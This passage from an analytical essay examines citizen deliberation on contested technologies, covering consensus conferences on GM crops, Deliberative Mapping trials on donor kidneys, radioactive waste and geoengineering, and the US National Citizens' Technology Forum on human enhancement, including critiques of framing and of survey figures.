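| France, 1998 | Possible economic benefits; some members wanted a moratorium until conditions were met | Fear of multinationals' power over farmers; more public research; labels and tracing of food | Government announced stricter rules and more public research, in line with its existing direction |
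| Denmark, 1999 | No ban but very strict regulation; few or no direct advantages so far | Prevention of monopolies; access for developing countries | No documented effect on policy |

The panels' judgments differed in emphasis. The French panel was the only one to divide openly over a moratorium, and the Danes were the most doubtful that anyone needed the products yet. The panels met in different years and answered different questions, so these differences are weak evidence of national character. The French and Danish panels also met after the mad cow crisis of 1996, which had damaged trust in food regulators across Europe. The agreement among the three panels is more striking. None of them rejected the technology, and all of them attached conditions that went beyond safety.

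In *Democracy at its best*, Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe (2007) compared consensus conferences on genetically modified organisms in France, Norway and Denmark. They found that the countries differed on which goals were legitimate, how much lay knowledge was worth beside technical expertise, and what role laypeople should play. They therefore object to evaluations that assume everyone agrees on the purpose of a consensus conference.

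The French panel wanted a citizens' commission inside the scientific committee that advised the government. The parliamentary office that ran the conference recommended a separate body instead, and the office's president issued his own positions on several topics after hearing the panel. Anyone assessing the effect of lay judgment in France therefore has to separate the panel's views from those of the politician who passed them on. In Denmark, by contrast, the board's staff presented the panel's proposals as the citizens' own views and a basis for dialogue with decision makers.

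### Who sets the question

Levidow's main criticism is that organizers decide too much before the lay participants arrive. They choose the technology as the subject, so the panel discusses how to make it safe or acceptable rather than other ways of solving the same farming problem. Lay people then ask questions and experts answer them, so the experts' definition of the problem tends to prevail. Levidow writes that these exercises "tended to biotechnologise democracy", turning a conflict over what kind of agriculture a country wants into a list of safety rules and labels.

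His clearest example is a German exercise that had no lay panel. In the early 1990s a Berlin research center brought together about 50 supporters, opponents, regulators and representatives of farmers and consumers to assess crops genetically engineered to resist herbicides. Environmental groups wanted to compare these crops with other methods of weed control, but the organizers refused. Under their rules, the state had no grounds for a ban if critics failed to provide evidence of risk, but nothing followed if supporters failed to show benefits, as they were supposed to. The environmental groups left before the end, worn out by the expert reports they had to comment on. The coordinator, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that people who present their position as scientific cannot refuse to have it judged scientifically. That reply is reasonable for the claims about evidence, but it does not address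 the missing comparison, since a crop can be no riskier than today's intensive farming and still be a worse choice than some other method.

In Britain the organizers controlled less of the content. Two members of the steering committee tried to keep "extreme" opponents of biotechnology off the list of experts, but failed. However, the organizers allowed only one report, with no minority opinions. Panel members had discussed among themselves who was "in control" of the research and who would be accountable for it. Levidow argues that the report narrowed these worries to safety controls and patents. Some narrowing is likely whenever 16 people must agree on every sentence, regardless of who wrote the brief.

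The panels' own reports are the best evidence against the strong version of Levidow's criticism. The lay participants were asked about a technology but repeatedly brought up matters that a safety regulator would not consider. The Danes raised ethics in 1987 and monopolies in 1999, and the British raised patents. The 1999 panel also asked what benefits modified food offered and found almost no direct ones at the time. It wanted more public research money so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they were supposed to control. In 1987 the Danish parliament excluded animals from a research program, which is the kind of decision about what to develop that Levidow says these exercises keep out of reach.

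Levidow's evidence also has gaps. He attended only the public conclusion of the British conference and had not read the Danish panels' reports, relying mostly on other critics' accounts. Even so, a weaker version of his claim seems right: framing limits what panels conclude more than what they discuss. A panel asked how a country should manage modified crops will usually recommend management measures, even when its members have doubts about using the crops at all.

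Loosening the organizers' control creates a different problem. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a series of several hundred public meetings open to anyone, which drew over 20,000 people. Most participants were critical or skeptical of genetically modified crops, and an industry coalition said activists had hijacked the debate. The organizers also ran separate discussion groups that excluded people who were politically active on the issue. They gave these groups reading material with opposing views but removed the names of the sources. The official evaluators questioned how much this material could mean to people who did not know where it came from.

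### How lay panels judge experts

A Danish panel that met in May of the same year shows why the source matters. Its subject was environmental economics, which puts prices on things like clean air so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of protecting them. The panel was therefore judging a field of expertise with some of that field's practitioners present. Nine of the 19 experts had trained as economists, and seven of those nine specialized in environmental economics. The other ten included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist and a nature conservation campaigner.

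Environmental politics were heated at the time. A new government had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute for environmental assessment under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted. The panel read in its introductory material that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this helped lead the panel to answer "yes, but", because a flat rejection would have looked naive.

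The panel's own slogan was "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". It called the method a useful practical tool, provided that economists stated their uncertainties publicly in every analysis and experts from other disciplines helped to design and check the studies. Its other conditions were that politicians, not economists, should set the goals and deal with the ethics, and that they should give weight to the precautionary principle, the idea that serious possible harm can justify action before proof is complete.

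One dispute was about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Damage worth 100 million kroner in 50 years counts as about 23 million today at a rate of 3 percent, and as the full 100 million at zero. The sociologist, who knew the economists' survey methods at first hand, proposed zero. She knew this would invalidate much of their analysis. Her proposal drew the economists into a public argument that showed how much they disagreed among themselves. The panel's report then listed the disagreement as a problem and asked economists to agree on a rate. The economists had treated the rate as a technical matter, but the lay participants worried that someone could manipulate the result by choosing a convenient number.

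Blok found some of the sociologist's other points in the report almost word for word. The panel also seems to have taken a good deal from a natural scientist who spoke about "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet thought to look for. Both could challenge the economists on technical points while talking openly about values. The representatives of the conservation group and the national ethics council made moral objections without technical arguments, which Blok judged easier for listeners to dismiss as vague. The economists defended themselves by saying that a number is better than no number, and by blaming uncertainty on gaps in the natural sciences. According to the project coordinator, panel members "lost some respect" for the economists because they did not seem to listen. Some of the economists later made the same complaint about the panel.

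The lay participants looked at whether experts admitted uncertainty, whether they disagreed among themselves and who might gain from the answer. They did not simply defer to the experts, as some critics of the British conference said its panel had. These checks are sensible for people who cannot redo the calculations, but they are open to abuse because a confident and likable expert can be wrong. Blok watched the public sessions but had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he cannot show whether the sociologist persuaded the participants or put into words what they already thought.

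The panel asked for other scientists to check economists but did not propose any lay members. The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the report. The coordinator called the lack of interest disappointing and unusual. Blok attributes it to the government having committed itself to environmental economics before the panel met.

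## Deliberative Mapping of organ transplants, radioactive waste and geoengineering

In Deliberative Mapping, the most developed version of the parallel format, specialists and citizens both rank the options, each group using its own criteria. In a consensus conference, by contrast, the experts only answer questions, so nobody learns how they would rank the options. Researchers at University College London, the University of Sussex and the Policy Studies Institute devised the method with money from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and first used it between 2001 and 2003 on Britain's shortage of donor kidneys. Trials on radioactive waste in 2004 and geoengineering in 2012 followed.

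According to the STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes*, a guide to research methods, Deliberative Mapping aims to show systematically where people's opinions and framings differ. Although the organizers were not looking for consensus, specialists and citizens agreed on much of the ranking in the kidney and geoengineering trials, and it is not obvious why.

### From scores to a ranking

"Specialists" here include people with a stake in the issue as well as technical experts. Each specialist works individually in a long interview with a researcher and a computer program, while citizens work in small panels. Both groups start from the researchers' list of options and may add their own. They choose criteria, score each option on each criterion and then weight the criteria.

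The Deliberative Mapping team's 2004 user guide divides the citizens' work into six sessions. By the fourth, the panel has agreed on criteria and its members have put provisional scores on posters. The citizens then spend a day with the specialists, with a public question session in the morning and a "specialist fair" in the afternoon, where they can talk to any specialist they like. In the fifth session they revise their scores and divide 100 points among the criteria, and in the sixth they review the results.

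To turn scores into a ranking, the researchers first rescale them. On each criterion, the lowest score that any option received becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

They then multiply each rescaled score by the weight of its criterion and add up the results. *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal* (Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues, 2013) gives the formula, slightly simplified here, as R = Σ(S × W), where R is an option's overall performance, S its score on a criterion and W that criterion's weight.

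Specialists give two scores each time, one pessimistic and one optimistic, because an option's performance often depends on facts not yet known or on how people would carry it out. In the geoengineering trial, a volcanologist called spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere "terrifyingly good value for money" at around a billion dollars for delivery alone, but the option scored poorly if the cost included compensation for regions harmed by its side effects. The gap between the two scores shows how unsure the specialist is, which a single score would hide.

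In the following invented example, a specialist scores three ways of helping kidney patients from 0 to 100 on two criteria. The number of people helped has a weight of 60, and safety has a weight of 40.

| Option | People helped | Safety | People helped, rescaled | Safety, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better hospital coordination | 45–55 | 80–90 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.8–1.0 | 62–82 |
| Disease prevention | 30–60 | 75–90 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.7–1.0 | 40–88 |
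| Pig kidneys | 20–70 | 40–65 | 0–1.0 | 0–0.5 | 0–80 |

Coordination has the best pessimistic total and prevention the best optimistic one. Pig kidneys come last on both, but their optimistic total is better than the pessimistic total of either alternative. If the specialist gave 72 or more of the 100 points to the number of people helped, pig kidneys would have the best optimistic total.

Rescaling also makes the ranking depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the specialist adds a fourth, very dangerous option that scores 0 on safety. The safety scale now extends lower, so pig kidneys score higher on it. Their best case rises from 80 to about 89 and overtakes prevention, even though the specialist's opinion of pig kidneys hasn't changed. A careful specialist would correct for this by giving safety more weight, but might not notice the problem when hurried.

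In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Specialists who reject that trade-off can rule out an option on principle. In the geoengineering trial, four of the twelve specialists ruled out the reflective particles on this basis, and five ruled out carrying on as usual.

The specialists in that trial could watch the ranking change as they adjusted the weights, and all of them ended up satisfied that the weights represented their views. Seeing the ranking change helps people catch mistakes, but it also lets them adjust the weights until the ranking matches what they already thought. Seven of the specialists added nine options of their own between them, and five of these came first in the ranking of the specialist who proposed them.

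### The shortage of donor kidneys

The kidney trial had 17 specialists, 12 men and 5 women. They included professors of medicine, a health economist and managers from a pharmaceutical company and a company developing animal-to-human transplants. The group also included a transplant patient, the national secretary of the Guild of Catholic Doctors, a practitioner of complementary medicine and a research director from Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare group.

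The 34 citizens came from the London borough of Camden. The researchers divided them into four panels by sex and social class. They separated men and women because they expected people to talk more freely about medical matters in single-sex groups, and they used class as a rough proxy for education. The panels met every two weeks between April and July 2002.

Everyone scored six common options:

- improving existing transplant services
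- encouraging healthier living, so that fewer people need a kidney
- encouraging living donors
- presuming consent to donation after death unless a person has opted out
- growing tissue from stem cells
- transplanting organs from genetically modified pigs

Better transplant services and healthier living ranked highest. Specialists and citizens both ranked pig organs last, and the citizens rated them even lower after meeting the specialists.

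Davies and Burgess (2004), in *Challenging the ‘view from nowhere’*, analyzed what the citizens said about that meeting, which 12 of the specialists attended. The citizens gave most credit to the "doctors", a group that included a Department of Health official with a hospital background and a representative of the British Medical Association. These specialists seemed to doubt that pig organs or stem cells would work well enough, or soon enough, to help current patients. The drop in the marks for pig organs therefore looks like a change, prompted by the specialists, in the citizens' assessment of the technology itself. Davies and Burgess do not trace any changes in the specialists' scores, so their account provides no evidence that the citizens influenced the specialists.

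The citizens trusted the doctors because they thought years of work with patients had taught the doctors what goes wrong in hospitals, and because the doctors listened. They said the two specialists from biotechnology companies had tunnel vision, but did not think these specialists were lying. One woman complained that whatever she asked, "they would drag you into their terms of reference". The complementary practitioner persuaded the fewest people, although many found him pleasant. Some of the men disliked his dismissal of conventional medicine, when other specialists had been willing to combine it with complementary medicine.

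Agreement also affected which specialists the citizens trusted. A woman the researchers call Aimee divided the specialists into "the good guys and the bad guys", and said the good guys were saying much the same as her own panel. People who trust the experts they already agree with tend to become more certain of their existing views. That could explain some of the fall in the marks for pig organs, since the citizens already had doubts about them.

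The panels also differed in what they wanted from the day. The men mostly wanted to learn from the specialists, and they looked for signs that a specialist worked well with other professions and was regulated. A driver on the working-class men's panel felt "a little bit better" about the pharmaceutical company after its manager described the rules it had to follow. But he also found that the specialists' opening remarks had eliminated half his questions, and men on his panel worried about looking uninformed.

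Many of the women wanted the specialists to learn something from the exchange too. They had cared for relatives and dealt with hospitals, and they thought specialists had lost sight of how ordinary people would react to new kinds of transplant. Several left frustrated. One said that much of the day had been "paying lip service", and another thought the citizens should have been at the front, telling the professionals what they thought. This complaint is serious because the designers wanted both sides to take part on equal terms. Citizens and specialists filled in the same kind of score sheet, but the specialists did most of the talking at the meeting.

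Davies and Burgess avoid presenting these as natural differences between men and women. With only one panel for each combination of sex and class, a few talkative members could have shaped a panel's discussion. Panel members also influence each other's scores, so the trial comes closer to four independent lay judgments than to 34, and all of them come from one part of London.

A trial of that size can show that people with no medical training can complete a demanding appraisal and explain their choices, but not how the British public or the medical profession would rank the options. Burgess, Stirling and colleagues (2007), in *Deliberative mapping*, call the method "a robust decision-support tool", but they designed it, and one trial is weak evidence of robustness. A better test would be to repeat the exercise with new panels and specialists and see whether the same options ranked highest.

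### Radioactive waste

The next trial was part of a real policy process. In 1997 the British government had refused permission for an underground rock laboratory at Sellafield, where most of the country's high-level radioactive waste is stored. Six years later it appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, or CoRWM, to recommend a long-term solution. In its final report, CoRWM (2006) wrote that the solution had to be publicly acceptable as well as technically achievable.

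The committee spent part of 2004 testing methods, including a trial of Deliberative Mapping in June and July, described in *Citizens and specialists deliberate options* (Burgess, Chilvers and colleagues, 2004). The option of firing the waste into space did badly, according to *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014). The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the committee's provisional shortlist in 2005 left out both space and burial in ice sheets. This is weak evidence that the trial influenced the committee, because the danger of a rocket exploding would probably have ruled out space anyway.

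For the committee's main assessment, nearly 200 experts scored the shortlisted options on 11 criteria, such as safety, cost and the burden on future generations. Four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people advised on which criteria mattered, and the committee consulted the public and interest groups on how to weight them. *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) describes the principle behind this, which was to take values from the public and interest groups and judgments of performance from experts. For subjects such as the effects on local communities, however, the committee counted local people as the experts.

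In Deliberative Mapping, by contrast, citizens also judge how well an option would perform. The committee's arrangement makes better use of technical knowledge, but it assumes that scoring involves no values, which is doubtful for a criterion like the burden on future generations. It also limited what the public could change, because most of the options scored the same or nearly the same on most criteria, and a criterion's weight doesn't affect the order of options that tie on it. Evaluators whom Espejo quotes concluded that the committee's overall judgment had, if anything, counted for more than the arithmetic.

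The evaluators were also uneasy about the timing. The committee finished an early round of shortlisting before it had most of the final reports from its public consultation, so people could easily think that its members had already made up their minds. Some critics of the nuclear industry declined to serve as experts, perhaps because they thought the process was too narrow.

Chilvers and Burgess, who had helped run the Deliberative Mapping trial, criticized the process in *Power relations* (2008). They found that the trial, the design of the committee and the wider politics of energy had strong framing effects, which marginalized some kinds of knowledge and argument. They warned that such exercises may reduce public trust if the organizers do not admit who holds the power. The committee compared methods of disposal but not sites, although people in Copeland, the district around Sellafield,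 feared that the waste would stay there by default. It also took no position on whether Britain should build new reactors.

The trial was a test run lasting a few weeks. It could show whether citizens and specialists were able to do this kind of work on an especially bitterly disputed subject, but not whether their judgments would influence a committee that was still choosing its methods.

### Geoengineering in Norfolk

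Geoengineering means deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. Some proposals would take carbon dioxide out of the air, and others would reflect sunlight back into space. The 2012 trial compared three such proposals with three ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation) and with doing nothing new. The geoengineering options were biochar (charcoal mixed into soil to store carbon), machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and stratospheric aerosol injection (spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere). The mitigation options were voluntary low-carbon living, offshore wind power and a new international carbon market.

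The researchers recruited 14 citizens from the English county of Norfolk, excluding people with environmental expertise. Thirteen attended and worked in separate groups of men and women. The researchers also chose 12 specialists from universities, campaign groups, industry and government. The citizens spent a day discussing the options and agreeing on criteria. Several weeks later, all but one citizen, who was ill, returned for a half-day meeting with the specialists and did their scoring the same afternoon. Only two specialists came, the volcanologist and the manager of an international conservation charity, so one of the researchers summarized the views of the other ten.

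Citizens and specialists both rated low-carbon living and offshore wind clearly above the other options. Aerosol injection and business as usual did worst, and the carbon market was in the middle with biochar and air capture. The usual summary that mitigation beat geoengineering is therefore true of low-carbon living and offshore wind, but not of the carbon market.

The groups did not all agree. The industry specialists ranked air capture first. Among the citizens, the men ranked aerosol injection above air capture, while the women did the reverse. The women also scored the carbon market far lower than the men, probably because they misunderstood it, since some talked about wars over carbon credits. Readers cannot tell from a total score whether it reflects a considered objection or a mistake.

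Citizens objected to aerosol injection partly because it would treat the symptom and partly because nobody could ask the whole world for consent. Many had first thought of it as science fiction. After the joint session some became more cautiously supportive, which Bellamy and colleagues attribute to hearing that scientists were working on it. They add that the two visitors did not promote geoengineering, but both had argued for research on it in earlier interviews, and nobody present had argued against it. Nobody can measure the change because the Norfolk citizens, unlike the panels in the kidney trial, did not score the options before the meeting.

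The trial could provide even less evidence about lay influence on experts. Ten of the specialists never met the citizens. The researchers interviewed the specialists again a few weeks later, but used these interviews to show them the initial results and ask for their reflections.

Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers were small and do not claim to represent the public. A trial this size can map the kinds of reasons people have for and against each option, but not estimate how common those reasons are, and one person can shift the result for a sector. For example, a manager from an engineering institution ranked geoengineering above mitigation and added two versions of air capture to the list, which may account for much of industry's preference.

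### Why citizens and specialists agreed

The agreement may seem to show that lay people checked the experts' ranking and found it sound. The STEPS Centre argues similarly that common ground is "all the more robust for being so strongly tested", because the participants start from such different places.

But the Norfolk test was not very strong. Citizens and specialists received the same seven main options, in the researchers' wording, and the citizens scored them a few hours after questioning two of the specialists. The options were also at different stages of development. Offshore wind meant building more turbines, while aerosol injection meant funding research. Both groups may have given the research projects lower scores simply because they were further from use.

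Similar rankings can also hide disagreement about the facts. The citizens thought low-carbon living would be the most effective option. In their paper on the specialists, Bellamy and colleagues report that the specialists scored it very poorly on effectiveness because they doubted that people would change their habits without regulation or a disaster. The later paper on the citizens nevertheless counts the two groups as agreeing on this point. If the earlier account is right, both groups ranked the option near the top but made opposite predictions about whether it would work, so their similar rankings confirm little.

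The other explanation is that the design produced the agreement, because the researchers allowed a wide range of criteria and chose diverse specialists. The Norfolk evidence fits this better. The citizens had little or no influence on the specialists' ranking, which already placed aerosol injection near the bottom. Earlier expert assessments had often preferred aerosol injection to other kinds of geoengineering, but they relied mainly on technical criteria and cost. Some of the Norfolk specialists also thought it would cool the planet very well, and the volcanologist called it "alarmingly easy". It did worst on the environment, politics, social acceptability and ethics.

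In the first interviews, nine of the twelve specialists gave only arguments in favor of geoengineering research, two gave only arguments against it and one gave both, so the researchers had not filled the group with opponents. Specialists can support research and still hope never to use the results, so the low scores they gave geoengineering are consistent with that support. But the scores suggest that broader criteria can change an expert ranking even without lay participants. The researchers could check this by recalculating the specialists' totals with only effectiveness, feasibility and cost. If aerosol injection rose sharply, the extra criteria would be responsible for its low ranking.

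The Norfolk result also comes partly from a longer list of options, since earlier assessments mostly left mitigation out and so could not have ranked geoengineering below it. The kidney trial is harder to interpret because citizens and specialists had more contact. Its specialists also included a patient, an animal welfare campaigner and a medical ethicist, who were likely to raise many of the concerns that a lay panel might have added. A group of only transplant surgeons and biotechnology managers might have ranked pig organs higher, but nobody ran that comparison.

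The lists of criteria are the most direct evidence of what the Norfolk citizens contributed. The citizens produced 32 criteria, which the researchers sorted into seven groups, and the specialists produced 61 in eight groups. Six groups appeared in both lists. Only the citizens' list had a separate group for safety, but the specialists covered it under other headings.

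## Panels on nanotechnology in the United States and Britain

Nanotechnology works with substances 100 nanometers across or smaller. It became a political subject in the United States and Britain in 2003. An American law of that year called for regular public discussion of nanotechnology research, through means such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences. In Britain, an intervention by the Prince of Wales helped stir public concern, according to Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*.

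In 2008, organizers in the United States measured participants' opinions before and after they deliberated about nanotechnology, but the exercise wasn't tied to a pending official decision. British organizers consulted the public that year about a decision on research funding, but left less evidence of whether participants' opinions had changed.

### Six panels in one month

Researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University ran the American exercise, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in March 2008. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to extend what people can do. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes the forum as a Danish consensus conference adapted to a country too large for everyone to meet in one room.

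Panels of 9 to 15 people met in or near Atlanta, Berkeley, Denver, Madison, Phoenix and Durham, New Hampshire. Each panelist received a 61-page briefing, and each panel met for a first weekend. All six panels then joined nine two-hour online sessions. In some of these, they questioned five academics, including a brain-implant researcher, a specialist in medical regulation and a philosopher. On a second weekend, each panel wrote its own report. Panelists earned $500 for completing the process. They also answered a long questionnaire at the start and the end, so the forum combined a consensus conference with the before-and-after survey of a deliberative poll.

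The briefing included fictional scenes from the future. In one, a brain chip feeds information to its owner at night, but the owner gradually loses the ability to sleep and has to wear a magnetic cage around the head. Scientists had checked that the scenes were technically plausible. Even so, a vivid story about insomnia could turn readers against brain implants before they discussed them.

The six panels mostly set conditions on the technologies rather than rejecting them, and five called for public and private investment. All six worried about whether regulation would be effective, and some wanted a new agency while others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted more public information. Five asked for fair access to enhancements and for international safety standards, and five wanted money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. Four wanted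 ethicists to have a formal role in decisions.

### Which uses lost support

The questionnaires show a sharper change. Cobb, who ran the surveys, asked about five imaginary products.

| Product | Oppose, before | Oppose, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from one brain to another | 30% | 51% | 31% | 11% |
| Devices that feed information to a sleeping person | 27% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
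| Drugs that stop prisoners from escaping | 41% | 51% | 34% | 26% |
| Bionic eyes that zoom in | 14% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% | 89% | 89% |

Panelists became more opposed to everything except the one medical product, although the change on prison drugs was small enough to be chance. They had come to distinguish more firmly between preventing illness and improving on health, rather than turning against implants as such. Five of the panels also put prevention ahead of enhancement in their reports. Average support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale, a larger drop than for health services, energy, space or weapons.

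Cobb points out that national polls had found much the same preference for medical uses among Americans who had not deliberated. A decision maker who wanted to know only that preference would not have needed to pay for a forum.

The panelists learned a good deal. They answered an average of 3.97 out of six multiple-choice questions correctly before the forum and 5.27 after it. Cobb also calculated a stricter score, from −6 to 12, that gave no credit for lucky guesses and took points away for confident mistakes. That score rose from 3.72 to 8.96.

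But neither score predicted what panelists thought of the technology or how their opinions changed. This may be because several questions asked for definitions, such as what a "transhumanist" is, and knowing the answer does not help anyone decide whether a brain implant is a good idea. Cobb suggests a similar explanation. Still, his data do not support the usual argument for these events, that people change their minds because they become better informed.

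### Risks, benefits and the undecided

The forum became known for a different figure, published in a July 2008 press release from North Carolina State University. *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reported that 82 percent of participants were at least somewhat certain before the forum that the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 66 percent were afterwards. Cobb's 2011 article seems to show the opposite, because it reports that the share of participants who expected more benefit than risk doubled.

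| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks equal benefits | 16% | 23% |
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

The 82 and 66 percent in the press release probably come from another question, because Hamlett and colleagues report the two sets of numbers separately and use the word "certain" only for the first. Leaving out people without an opinion does not produce the published figures. It gives a fall from 51 percent (23 out of 45) to 47 percent (46 out of 97) in the share expecting more benefit than risk. Also leaving out those who thought risks and benefits equal gives a fall from 79 to 62 percent, which is closer but still not a match.

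Leaving out the undecided does explain a different discrepancy. According to Hamlett and colleagues, the share of panelists who thought insurers should pay for most enhancements fell from 74 to 55 percent. In Cobb's article, it fell only from 40 to 38 percent. Almost half the panelists were unsure at first, and removing the unsure from both surveys turns Cobb's figures into those of Hamlett and colleagues, within a point for rounding. The larger change was in the share who wanted individuals to pay, which rose from 14 to 32 percent.

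The same thing happened with worry and hope. In the 2008 report, worry rose from 65 to 80 percent and hope stayed at 98 percent, but those figures cover only people who had some feeling about human enhancement. The fuller tables in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) make it possible to count everyone. On that basis, worry rose from about 42 to 80 percent and hope from about 68 to 95 percent. The increases were nearly always due to people who had felt neither before and now felt one or, often, both.

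This matters for the claim that learning about a technology makes people afraid of it. Over half of the panelists first assessed the risks during the forum. Before it, the few panelists with an opinion thought the benefits would outweigh the risks by about four to one, while the opinions formed during the month split almost evenly. The favorable share of opinions could therefore have fallen without anyone turning against the technology. Cobb found no statistically significant change in the average answer.

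### A test for group polarization

A critic of deliberation could accept these numbers as accurate and still distrust the judgments they record. In a panel where seven of ten people like a technology, members will hear more arguments for it than against it, and the other three may also want to fit in. The panel then grows more favorable, an effect called group polarization, even though nobody has offered a better argument. The same effect can just as easily make a wary panel more fearful.

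Cobb looked for two signs of polarization in each city. The answers to his questions ran from 1 to 3, with 2 as the neutral midpoint. Polarization should move a panel's average further from the midpoint, so an average that started at 2.4 should rise and one that started at 1.7 should fall. The answers should also move closer together as dissenters give in.

He found little of either. On risks and benefits, one of the six panels moved further in its original direction. On worry, all six started on the unworried side, and only Madison moved further that way, by a tenth of a point. The result for hope fits polarization better, since all six started hopeful and four became more so. But these changes were small, and none was statistically significant. On each question, the answers bunched together in only one or two cities.

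Cobb's table on risks and benefits probably has an error. It shows Madison's average falling from 2.5 to 2.1, but the counts in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens* show it rising from 2.1 to 2.5. The other cities' combined answers also fit better if the "before" and "after" averages were swapped. With the averages reversed, two of the six panels would have moved as polarization predicts, which would not change Cobb's conclusion.

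The answers to the product questions support the same conclusion. At first, more panelists supported than opposed both the bionic eyes and the devices for sleepers, but by the end more opposed them. If panelists had simply moved toward the majority view, support should have grown.

The test was weak, however. Each city supplied only 6 to 14 usable answers, so only a very large shift could have been significant. California's change on worry rests on three people. The organizers had also designed the forum to prevent polarization, with trained moderators and online sessions that exposed each panel to five others. Few panelists had strong views on enhancement at the start, and Cobb warns that a more contentious subject, such as stem cells, might have gone differently. It is fair to conclude that a carefully run forum on an unfamiliar subject did not visibly polarize its panelists. The larger,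 randomized poll in Tanzania is better evidence on whether deliberation polarizes people in general.

### Who the panelists were

The press release said that educating the public "causes" people to become more worried and cautious. The forum had no comparison group to support this, and the before and after percentages come from slightly different groups, with 85 panelists in the first risk-benefit figures and 68 in the second. Those who did not complete the final questionnaire were almost all white, and unusually rich and well educated. Their absence made the remaining group more like the country as a whole, but it could also account for part of any change in the percentages.

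Few of the panelists were Republicans, though Republicans made up 27 percent of the country. Thirty-one percent of panelists had been to graduate school, compared with 9 percent of Americans. If views on enhancement depend on religion or trust in government, a panel this unrepresentative could easily miss an important objection.

Some panelists were also not typical laypeople. The organizers meant to exclude anyone who worked for a business involved in the technologies, but *Imagining Ordinary Citizens* reports that 14 of those selected said they worked for one. One panelist called herself a transhumanist (a supporter of enhancing human beings through technology), and another had a nanotechnology-based implant.

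The panels also differed from each other, although they had all read the same briefing and heard the same experts. In Madison, where panelists were especially well educated and knew more about the subject, the number who expected more risk than benefit fell from three to one. In the other five cities combined, the share who expected this rose from 3 to 33 percent. A single panel, which is all that most consensus conferences have, could have shown either a rise or a fall in concern.

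### What the panelists thought of it

Powell, Delborne and Colin observed the Madison panel, and one of them also ran its meetings. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* (2011) compares the organizers' account with the panelists' own, drawing on interviews with the 14 members. Recordings of 13 interviews survived. All 13 panelists said they had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings, but only five said the same of the online sessions without reservation.

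Online, only some panelists could write messages at any one time. Hardly anyone could dominate under that rule, and Cobb's surveys would record no harm from it. One panelist said it was hard to dominate "when you're only chat-active one-sixth of the time", but another said there had been no conversation at all. Across all six cities, the share of panelists who preferred meeting in person rose from 33 to 70 percent during the month.

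The more serious complaint was about framing. In the second and third online sessions, panelists from every city made more than 40 comments or queries about the environment, health and safety. They asked how factory workers might breathe in tiny particles and where the waste would go. The moderators repeatedly told them this was off topic because the forum was about human enhancement, not products like stain-resistant trousers.

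Several panelists kept asking about pollution after the national organizers had ruled such questions out. A Native American woman on the Arizona panel asked how her people, who relied on medicines from the earth, could object if nanotechnology polluted the land. After several exchanges, she wrote that she gave up trying to explain. Powell and colleagues asked the organizers why they had excluded these questions and received no answer. The organizers may have wanted to discuss technologies that did not exist yet and seen pollution from existing products as a different topic. They may also have needed to keep a crowded online session under control.

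Either way, the restriction probably affected the risk assessments. One Madison panelist had accepted an expert's assurance that scientists were dealing with safety. She then read about the hazards on her own, became "a lot more cautious", and wished she had known about them before the last session. Three of the six panels included environmental concerns in their reports despite the moderators' restriction, so it narrowed the discussion but didn't fully determine the conclusions.

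These interviews come from one city, and the interviewers had also run the local meetings. Panelists may have been too polite to criticize those meetings, and harder on the distant organizers of the online sessions. But the online transcripts, which cover all six cities, confirm the argument about the environment.

### No one to receive the reports

When Powell and colleagues asked whether the Madison report would have any impact, one panelist said yes and five said no. The other seven were unsure or merely hopeful. Nearly all of them saw the forum as a research project, and one said that "we were more of an experiment than anything else".

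They had good reason to think so. During recruitment, the organizers indicated that the forum would produce recommendations for policymakers, but they promised the panelists only that they would distribute the reports widely. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later book chapter, acknowledges that the forum had no formal or direct link to policymakers' decisions. In March 2009 several of the researchers briefed a group in Congress that followed nanotechnology, but there is no sign that a law or a budget changed as a result.

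The frustration showed in the surveys. By the end, panelists felt more competent to take part in politics but slightly less confident that the government would listen to people like them. Cobb attributes the loss of confidence to the lack of a link with policy, and calls it a warning to anyone designing such an event.

### The British dialogue on nanomedicine

*Special deliveries get smaller* (Corbyn, 2008) reports that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's main public funder of nanotechnology, had £15 million to offer for research on nanotechnology in healthcare. The council could afford to concentrate on only one or two areas, and had planned from the start to let the public help choose them. Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, written the year before, mentions that the council was commissioning a citizens' jury for this purpose.

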